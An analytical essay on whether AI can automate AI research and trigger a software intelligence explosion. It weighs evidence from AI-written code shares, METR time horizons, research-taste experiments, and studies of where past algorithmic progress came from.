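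These two figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5 per cent. A saving of 1 per cent is a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 1.01, and doubling efficiency would take about 70 such gains. Still, this was one full cycle of self-improvement, because Gemini helped make the training of Gemini more efficient, and it required no new mathematics.

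### Why a proof is easier to test than a training idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the theorems matter less than the methods that produced them. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says those methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He also says that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign, in answer to the suspicion that companies only announce the famous problems that happen to be easy for AI.

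His answer on selection is convincing, but his step from mathematics to AI research is less so, because tests vary enormously in the resources they require. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checker went through the full proof in under 28 minutes. The proof is one of the longest ever written, and a single pass was enough to settle whether it was correct.

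A training idea has no such check. Suppose the final scores of two identical training runs typically differ by 1 per cent by chance, and a new method raises the score by 0.5 per cent. To be reasonably sure that the improvement is real, researchers need about 32 runs with the method and 32 without it. If the improvement is half as large, they need four times as many. Using small runs makes this practical, but the result may not hold in large runs.

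The difference affects how AI learns as well as how people check its work. A developer can reward a model for every proof that the kernel accepts, over millions of attempts, because checking each proof takes little compute. Rewarding it for good training ideas in the same way would mean running experiments for each attempt. So we should expect AI to improve faster at mathematics than at inventing training methods, and we can't judge the size of that gap from a year of impressive theorems alone.

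Kernels are much closer to mathematics in this respect. A computer can run a new kernel, compare its output with the old one's and time it within seconds or minutes. Much of AI engineering is like this, and Yudkowsky's argument seems right for that work.

### What is left of the mathematics objection

The results of 2026 refute the claim that AI can't supply deep mathematics any time soon. Even if the proofs only combine known ideas, a combination that solves a problem people had worked on for 167 years is deep enough for most purposes. If better AI depends on solving a well-defined mathematical problem, a solution may now come soon.

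The results leave open whether AI can supply a theory that nobody has stated, such as the missing theory of learning. In all five cases, people had written down the question long before, and they had also stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. Fukui argues that once machines check proofs, the important human judgement shifts to choosing the formal statement. A proof checker can't confirm that a definition of learning is the useful one, so researchers would have to find out by training models with it.

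They also leave open whether AI needs such a theory. If enough improvements like AlphaEvolve's faster kernel remain to be found, AI could keep improving itself for a long time without new mathematics.

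## Can AI come up with good ideas for AI research?

Even small improvements need somebody to decide what to try. An AI research project usually has six steps: choosing a question, proposing an idea, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it and interpreting the results. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at some leading companies and helping with most of the other steps, but people still chose the questions.

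OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of its researchers' coding agents by type of work, using a classification from Epoch AI. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Sorting output this way probably understates planning a bit, because it takes one sentence to drop a project and thousands of lines of code to build one. But OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

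### Coding and running experiments

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure doesn't measure how much of the work Claude did. If engineers wrote as much code as before and Claude added four times that amount, its share would be 80 per cent without Claude having replaced any of them.

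OpenAI's main claim, made in September, is that it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still has to define the task and often help with it. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

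Without that help, agents completed 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours, according to OpenAI's November figures, which Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A system that completes fewer than half of these tasks alone is unlikely to be reliable on tasks that take days, so the "intern" still depends a lot on its supervisor. Results also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but only 25 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

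Still, AI help with engineering is improving quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomised trial in which every participant had to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. People working with Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per experimenter reached a record in August, although the company's compute had also grown. One OpenAI team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers.

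### What Anthropic's 26 per cent measures

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed an index of how much AI research is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records and internal messages, then sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded the task on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

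By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in this sense, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

Part of the jump from 1 to 26 per cent could come from where Anthropic drew the line. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement would have moved many of them past it at once. The tasks still below AL4 may be much harder to bring up to that level. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, has extrapolated the same data to forecast that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). His forecast assumes that choosing research directions is about as easy to automate as the work Claude has taken over so far.

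Claude is also grading its own contribution, and the tasks come from a month when staff already had capable agents and may have been taking on more of the work that agents make easy. The rise is too big for these problems to explain entirely, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

### METR's November update

METR is outside the AI companies and tests their models on tasks that it also gives to people. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes about half the time. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its collection.

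Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. A few months earlier, Anthropic had expected models to reach week-long tasks in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

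Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, then had its own researchers score the designs, and the researchers considered none of them useful. Designing such tests is a small piece of real AI research, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and how to measure it, and METR's staff do this for a living. Models also did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments.

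Measurement is getting harder partly because the tasks are getting so long. Timing five experts on a month-long task takes five months of expert labour, so METR has to estimate the length of some tasks instead. Even the times it has measured are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR's analysis treats the average time of successful attempts as exact and ignores failed ones. He finds that a plausible systematic error would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92. These errors hardly affect the trend, though. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis he tried, and a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

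Open-ended tasks are a more serious problem. Somebody with good judgement has to score every answer, and we can't judge how good a person's idea would have been from how many hours they would need.

### Designing experiments and choosing the next step

Designing and interpreting experiments is harder to measure than coding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment that bears on both skills. A group of agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap on a research task with a measurable result. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of it in a week.

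The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a normal week, but their computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. Their results are good evidence that AI can find better methods when it has a score to improve and can make many attempts. They are weaker evidence of research taste, since the agents could rely on trial and error.

The second experiment tested judgement more directly. Anthropic compared the next step Claude would take at difficult points in real research sessions with the researcher's own choice. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. It isn't entirely clear what the score means, because The Next Web says the experiment tested whether Claude could choose better than the researcher, but says the score measures how often Claude matched the researcher's judgement. Either way, Claude improved noticeably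 in five months at a kind of decision that researchers make routinely, though only within projects that somebody had already chosen.

### When experts carried out AI's ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the best controlled test of ideas themselves. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from an AI agent as more novel and exciting than ideas from human researchers. The 2025 study tested whether the AI ideas would still look better after somebody had tried them.

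Forty-three researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language, each tested one research idea. They chose some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or the AI had written it. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper, and weren't allowed to change the central method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the projects from 1 to 10.

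| Average score | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. The researchers spent about a sixth less time on the AI ideas, which might explain part of the drop. But they were slightly more familiar with the topics of the AI ideas, and reviewers thought both groups of projects followed the original ideas equally well.

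These results also cast doubt on human taste. The experts who read the ideas in advance preferred the AI ones, and on most measures their scores were only weakly related to the scores of the finished projects. The more exciting an AI idea looked on paper, the less exciting the finished project tended to be. If experts can't tell which ideas will work, an AI system doesn't need to be very good at predicting this to match them. The best researchers may have much better taste than the average expert, but this experiment doesn't measure that.

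The AI ideas also came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence of how good today's models are. Repeating it would be slow and expensive, since the 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of expert work. AI companies would probably replace the tested model before the new study was finished.

### Predicting what researchers will do next

Comparing AI's ideas with the papers that researchers later publish takes far fewer resources. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature as it stood in 2025 and asked for research proposals in four areas. It then measured how closely the more than 90,000 proposals matched what the same research communities published in 2026. The models scored about 26 per cent of the human level on matching the literature that the papers cited, and 18 per cent on matching their ideas.

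Taken together, the models' proposals could cite as wide a range of work as a research community does, and they took up the community's tasks and methods. But they rarely included the concrete approaches that researchers later used. This suggests that models are fairly good at finding a promising area and much worse at working out exactly what to do there, which fits METR's finding about test designs.

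But the benchmark rewards conventional ideas. A proposal better than anything published in 2026 would count as a miss, as would a good idea that nobody had time to try. A low score therefore shows that AI's ideas differ from people's, but only suggests that they are worse.

Such tests may also reward vagueness. Li, Tang and colleagues ran 624 forecasts across 52 topics for *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), allowing up to five guesses per forecast. Small Qwen2.5 models beat GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5 did worse than GPT-4.1. The Qwen2.5 models also made broader forecasts. Li and colleagues couldn't tell how much the breadth had helped, but a broad guess has more chances of matching something. Scores like these are therefore weak evidence about the trend in AI's research taste.

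### Can developers train research taste?

If taste is a skill, developers should be able to train it, provided they can find feedback. Past experiments are one source. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a dataset built from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their test scores. Each example contains a research goal, two competing ideas and the result that shows which idea won. Small language models learn from these examples to predict the winner before anyone runs the experiment.

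Another source is people's opinions. In *TIGER* (2026), a researcher rates ideas, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and a small language model learns to write ideas that the reward model scores highly. The resulting model could be a useful assistant to the researcher, but it also copies the researcher's mistakes. The experiment by Si and colleagues showed that experts' ratings of untested ideas can be badly wrong. Others have used how quickly a paper gathers citations, as *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) notes, but a paper can be popular without being right.

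Using AI to judge the ideas would be even cheaper, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers give too much weight to technical correctness and too little to novelty. A model trained to score well with such a reviewer would probably produce sound but unoriginal ideas.

Even mediocre taste in research ideas would make an AI valuable when compute is scarce. Suppose that 50 ideas out of 1,000 are good and a company has enough compute to test 100. If it picks them at random, it will find about five good ones. Now suppose an AI filter keeps 80 per cent of the good ideas and 20 per cent of the bad ones. It passes 40 good ideas and 190 bad ones, so testing 100 of those would turn up about 17 good ideas. The filter still passes almost five bad ideas for each good one, but the company finds more than three times as many good ideas with the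 same chips.

AI companies are better placed than academics to train such a filter. They have records of their own experiments, including failures that never appeared on a public leaderboard, and agents are adding to those records quickly. But some of the most important results come from large training runs, and no company has many of those to learn from.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of originality. Developers would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911, then see if it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. If it could, Hassabis would call it AGI, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

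His reason is that proving a conjecture and inventing one are different abilities. In an interview excerpted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he says that AI can play Go as well as a world champion, but asks whether a system could have invented Go. People had stated the famous conjectures that AI proved in 2026, so the proofs don't settle whether AI can invent one.

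A system trained on the knowledge of 1911 would have much to work with. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and, in 1911, a paper on how gravity bends light. Mathematicians had already developed the geometry of curved spaces that he would need. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain, so the system could check its answer against a known number. It would still have to supply the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and the equations that describe it.

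Passing would be strong evidence against the view that great insights are beyond AI, provided the test didn't give away the answer, which would be difficult to ensure. A few misdated documents could reveal it, and so could the instructions. Asking for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity gives the system the right question, and finding that question was a large part of Einstein's achievement. The mathematician David Hilbert reached closely related equations in the same month as Einstein, but only after hearing Einstein lecture on the problem.

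Failing would show much less than passing. The system might fail only because it had too little to learn from, since far less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train a leading model. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, so a system could easily fail and still match human researchers, which is the level where a fast takeoff starts.

The test also barely covers the feedback that AI research needs. Einstein could make a lot of progress by thinking and then check his theory against existing astronomical observations, whereas testing a training idea takes compute. A more relevant test would be to train a system on what people knew just before an important advance in AI, give it a fixed amount of compute, and see if it makes the same advance or a better one.

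### Is taste one more skill, or the last human bottleneck?

Benjamin Todd argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026) that taste is one more skill. He thinks sceptics who say that AI improves only at tasks with checkable answers, as many do, are confusing being worse at something with improving slowly. In his view, AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, partly because what it learns from checkable tasks carries over. He also argues that checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on such tasks but take longer. One of his examples is LMCA, a benchmark of over a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. He allows that research taste may be improving more slowly than most abilities.

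On the other side, there are signs that human judgement already limits the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise.

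But we would expect this on either view. If AI learns to code before it learns to choose research questions, people will spend more of their time choosing questions, even if AI will later learn to do that too. Part of the bottleneck is also checking agents' work, which people could do less of if agents became more reliable. To tell the two views apart, we need to know how fast AI's judgement is improving.

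There is little evidence on that. Claude's score on choosing the next step rose by 13 percentage points in five months, which fits Todd's view. METR's researchers found no useful test designs from AI, which shows that AI is bad at this kind of work now but doesn't show whether it is improving. AI seems likely to soon match most researchers at judgement within a project, where results come back in hours or days. It is much less clear when it will match them at choosing projects, where feedback is scarcer and slower.

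Even if people remain better at choosing research directions, progress could speed up a lot. Choosing a direction takes much less time than pursuing it, so one person with good taste could direct many more projects than before, as long as there is enough compute to run them. Something like this may already be happening at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is probably responsible for most of the recent doubling in the pace of progress there, even though none of the measured research work was fully autonomous.

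## How much past progress came from new ideas

People who think AI research depends on rare insights and people who think it depends on chips both rely on a view of how AI got this good. If most progress came from a few big ideas, research taste is very valuable, but if it came from ever larger training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips has lost its main source of improvement, however good its researchers are. Forecasters usually call everything except computing power "algorithmic progress", and researchers have only recently looked closely at what that includes.

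### How fast software has improved

The usual measure is how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated from 231 models that it halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months, which is a gain of a little under threefold a year. Anson Ho, who worked on that estimate, reviewed the later ones for Epoch AI in 2026. Most put the gain between 3 and 20 times a year, but their error ranges run from 1.1 to 300 times.

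The simplest method is to pick a level of capability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line to them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this at many levels, then takes a weighted average to get the figure in its title. Ho puts the median of its estimates at only 16× per year. There are so few models at each level that one unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

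The other method fits a statistical model of how capability depends on compute and release date. This requires some clearly false assumptions. For example, one of Ho's papers treated every company's software as equally good at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could have led it to overestimate the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Neither method captures post-training properly, because companies publish so little about the compute they use for it.

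Ho's best guess is that software gets about 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times, though he says his answer might change from day to day. Over three years, the bottom of that range compounds to an eightfold gain and the top to a 125,000-fold gain, so using a single number hides a lot of uncertainty.

Even the middle of the range, tenfold a year, is hard to reconcile with what developers changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies about a millionfold gain in efficiency between them. DeepSeek-V3 has a number of refinements that GPT-2 lacked, but the two models are built in much the same way.

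### Two changes did most of the work

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to look for the source of the gains. They started from the 2024 estimate, which implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They then trained a small Transformer, the type of network introduced in 2017 that lets each word in a passage draw directly on the others, and removed later improvements one at a time.

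Most of the improvements were small. Moving a step called normalisation made training 1.87 times as efficient, a better way of representing word order 1.44 times, and a newer activation function 1.17 times. No single removal reduced efficiency by as much as a factor of four.

The gains also didn't multiply. Four of the changes should have given a combined factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines had improved. Even after adding published estimates for things they couldn't test, such as better data, they could explain a factor of only about 60 at small scale, which left a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

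They found most of it by varying the amount of compute. The Transformer's main predecessor in language modelling was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. At about 10¹⁵ operations, an LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as a Transformer to do equally well, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ operations it needed 26 times as much. A November 2026 revision of the paper changed these figures to 7.9 and 29, but the gap still grows with compute.

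The gap grows because the two networks improve at different rates. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ for the LSTM and $C^{-\beta}$ for the Transformer, where $C$ is training compute and $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is then

$$G(C) \propto C^{\,\beta/\alpha \,-\, 1}$$

and it keeps growing for as long as the two slopes hold. A modern Transformer, by contrast, kept roughly the same modest lead over an old-fashioned one as both got bigger.

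The second important change was Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data. Developers had followed a 2020 rule that put too much compute into model size. In 2022, researchers found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. The old rule did little harm in small training runs but became more wasteful as runs grew.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2025. The table converts their gains since the LSTM into doublings, which can be added up, unlike the gains themselves.

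| Change | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 846 times | 9.7 |
| Chinchilla scaling | Nearly 10 times | 3.3 |
| Everything else they counted | About 2.6 times | 1.4 |
| Total | 21,400 times | 14.4 |

Two changes account for about nine-tenths of the doublings. The revised paper lowers the total up to 2023 from 6,930 to 3,360, with a range of 485 to 35,860 under different assumptions. The two changes still account for 88 per cent of the doublings.

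This explains how progress can look steady when new ideas are rare. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes imagines that developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and never improved their algorithms again, but kept making the models bigger. If the Transformer's lead over the LSTM was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, the standard method would record a tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, even though the algorithms hadn't changed.

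The measured rate therefore depends on the baseline. In the original paper, the same series of models gains 63 per cent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster could correctly predict that the first number will keep rising without knowing whether next year's algorithms will beat this year's.

### The same ideas on a fixed amount of compute

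For a software intelligence explosion, we need to know how much these ideas would have achieved if training runs had stayed the same size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes this comparison from the 2025 figures. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400 times along the path that training compute actually took, but only 155 times at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. Eight years is 96 months, so the doubling times are

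$$\frac{96}{\log_2 21{,}400} \approx \frac{96}{14.4} \approx 7 \text{ months} \qquad\qquad \frac{96}{\log_2 155} \approx \frac{96}{7.3} \approx 13 \text{ months}$$

Holding compute fixed roughly halves the speed of progress. This matters a lot for r, the returns to research, because the usual estimates attribute all of the faster progress made with growing compute to researchers.

Thirteen months may still be too short a doubling time to expect in the future, because most of the 155-fold gain came from one event, the arrival of the Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, when developers already had the Transformer, the paper's experiments predict a gain of only 2.85 times, or a doubling every 32 months. The dates are also debatable. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach, the paper's first author, spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58 times a year and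 a doubling time of about 18 months.

Gundlach checked this against the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. The contest is unusually clean evidence because contestants document every record and the sizes of the model and the data hardly change. Efficiency improved about 1.6 times a year. Compounded over the four years from 2019, that is almost 7 times, more than twice the gain predicted from the paper's experiments.

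He suspects the paper missed some innovations, but also that contestants found tricks which wouldn't work on larger models. Byrnes estimates a lower rate than the speedrun. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, add up to probably less than a factor of ten, or about 30 per cent a year. He says he has no experience of training language models, so his estimate relies mostly on other people's work.

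### Five orders of magnitude of extrapolation

Nobody has trained an LSTM with close to 10²³ operations. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ and the Transformer experiments at about 10¹⁸, so Ho calls it heroic to extend the lines by another five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the result. In the paper's extrapolation, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's lead by roughly 2.2, or about 50-fold over five such increases. If the true multiplier were 1.8, the lead would grow only 19-fold, and if it were 2.6, almost 120-fold.

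The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change its slope. Their own LSTM improved noticeably when they turned off dropout, a technique that most LSTMs of the time used.

The extrapolation implies that switching to Transformers brought a gain of about 91 times at the scale of 2017, while two earlier studies estimated 60 times and 20 to 50 times. So the paper may overstate the gain somewhat, but not wildly, at least at that scale. There are no comparable estimates for the far larger runs of 2025.

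It could also understate how much depends on scale. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network processes any given word, which saves compute. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test this design, and assumed it gives a constant gain of at most 2 times. Forethought points to two later studies in which the gain grows with compute, which would make mixture-of-experts a third idea that helps mainly in large runs. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, with one estimating 7 times for a run of 10²² operations and the other 20 times for a run a hundred times smaller.

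### Perhaps it was the data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues instead, from experience in the field, that few truly algorithmic improvements have had a massive impact and that better training data has mattered far more than most of them. Even the biggest exception, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, depends on having good problems. The companies now pay billions of dollars a year for data, which fits this view.

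Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and a co-author tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took public recipes for building a model and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, moving from the oldest data to the newest was worth a factor of 12.0 in compute. Moving from the oldest recipe to the newest was worth 3.7. (Both together gave about 15, far short of the 44 we would get by multiplying, so these gains overlap too.)

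This is the best direct evidence for Millidge's view, but it comes from models that are tiny by current standards. A small model can't store much, so it benefits from carefully selected text, whereas a large one may do better with a bigger, messier collection. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering the data helps less as compute grows, until not filtering is best. Patel and his co-author also point out that much of the work on models went into making huge training runs possible. An improvement that stops a large run from crashing doesn't help a small run that wouldn't have crashed anyway.

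Gundlach doubts that most progress came from better data, at least on general measures of performance. The developer Andrej Karpathy matched a small version of GPT-2 with about a tenth of the training text, but OpenAI had apparently trained wastefully by passing the same text through the model many times. Gundlach thinks better quality accounts for a factor of only 2 to 4, and that developers gained at least as much by learning how to use the data. He finds Millidge's claim more convincing for specialised tests such as advanced mathematics, where having seen something similar makes a big difference to the model's performance.

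Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, about a 600-fold drop. In Byrnes's rough breakdown, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, programming that suits the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

Ho thinks both explanations are partly right but neither is fully convincing. Scale can't easily explain why models improved a lot over the past year while training compute grew little, but better data probably can. Some data gains don't advance the frontier, though. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which can cut training compute by a factor of thirty or more. Someone has to build the large model first, so distillation helps followers catch up without making the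 best model better. This is a good reason not to use MIRI's figure of 60 in a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

If most past progress came from better data, the objection that insight is scarce looks weaker. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, training a model on each version of the data and keeping whichever works best. Discovering that a model learns more from textbooks than from spam, for example, doesn't take rare insight.

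### Would AI have to wait for new data?

Tom Reed, the former GovAI researcher who doubts that AI will find new paradigms, sees data as the main obstacle to a sudden takeoff. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that learning more efficiently from data can't solve the problem, because most of the data that AI would need doesn't exist yet. Code is unusual because the text on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, people have written descriptions and advice but left no record of the steps. Reed compares learning a job from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

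Reed thinks simulations wouldn't help much, because AI researchers confined to a data centre couldn't tell whether the skills they had practised worked outside it. Even in software, passing a test doesn't always mean being able to do the job. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code that an automatic grader had accepted on one popular benchmark.

Reed gave Transformer an example of how long collecting new data might take. Suppose every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions. Reed expects that the first attempt would take months of recordings and fail, and that researchers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Delays like these could add several years to a takeoff. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, described a similar shortage.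 To teach models to resist a certain kind of attack, he needs experts in that attack, and he can hire only a limited number.

Much of Reed's essay is about whether AI could quickly become superhuman at everything, including running a company or designing drones for a war. A fast takeoff in research ability requires less than that. But Reed told Transformer that AI research has the same problem, because skills such as research taste and running a huge computing cluster are mostly in people's heads.

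Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that AI companies do AI research themselves, so they can see where their systems fail at it and produce the missing training material. He thinks that once AI researchers have found a method that learns as efficiently as people do, AI will need little data to learn other jobs. If a thousand people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. He accepts that a trained network is bad at switching between domains, but says learning methods are good at it. For example, the method behind AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on one can't play the other.

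Davidson expects data to slow an intelligence explosion in two ways. Companies have so far improved their data largely by extracting what human experts know, which stops working once AI is better than the experts. AI also understands today's methods partly because people have written millions of pages about them, and no such pages will exist for a technique that an AI has just invented. He would be surprised if these problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

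He also argues that they wouldn't stop it from accelerating, because they would slow each step by about the same proportion. In the invented explosion from the start, the four doublings took about 5.5 months in all. If each took 50 per cent longer, they would take a little over 8 months, but each would still be quicker than the one before.

This reply works if missing data makes each step longer by some percentage, but not if it adds a fixed wait. A TSMC employee can't record a month of work in less than a month, however clever the AI is. If every doubling had to wait two months for new recordings, no doubling could take less than two months, and progress would soon stop accelerating. Davidson's case is strong for AI research done entirely on computers, where agents can generate their own experience quickly, but Reed's is stronger for everything that has to happen at the pace of the outside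 world. AI could therefore become very good at research years before its other abilities reached the same level.

### What a few large ideas imply for a takeoff

The history of language models partly supports both sides of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The Transformer seems to have mattered more than everything else combined, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a few ideas would matter enormously. But its advantage was modest until training runs became huge, and Hanson had expected ideas to become useful when hardware was cheap enough.

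This gives the insight objection some support, but less than it might seem. Of the two big changes, only the Transformer was a new design. Chinchilla scaling corrected a mistake, and researchers mainly needed many expensive training runs to find it. Byrnes suggests that this took until 2022 partly because the runs were so expensive, and partly because the mistake hadn't mattered much before then. A large automated workforce would probably be good at catching such errors if it had enough compute to look for them.

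The fixed-hardware objection has more support. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm raises capability only up to a limit set by the available training compute. Automated researchers could then greatly improve their algorithms but see little benefit until their company bought more chips. Fixed hardware also makes such improvements harder to recognise. An idea that gives a 100-fold gain in a giant run may give a 6-fold gain in a small one, or even make a small model worse, so researchers who can run only small tests might discard it.

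Real algorithms are probably less extreme than that. Ho says AI researchers might find many improvements that work equally well at any size, or a method that gets far more out of the largest runs a company can already afford. He suspects both are hard, since people would otherwise have found them by now. Better data might also avoid the limit, if its benefits don't depend on scale. After his review, Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, though he doesn't rule it out.

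On the other side, Forethought points out that if each increase in scale makes new ideas worth using, researchers today can't know how many will become worthwhile at scales nobody has reached. Training runs now use roughly 10²⁷ operations. If companies automated their research only once they could afford runs of 10³², the AI researchers would have a fixed but huge stock of chips and could try ideas that had never been worth testing before. Some of those ideas might be easy to spot. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that it would take little research taste to notice.

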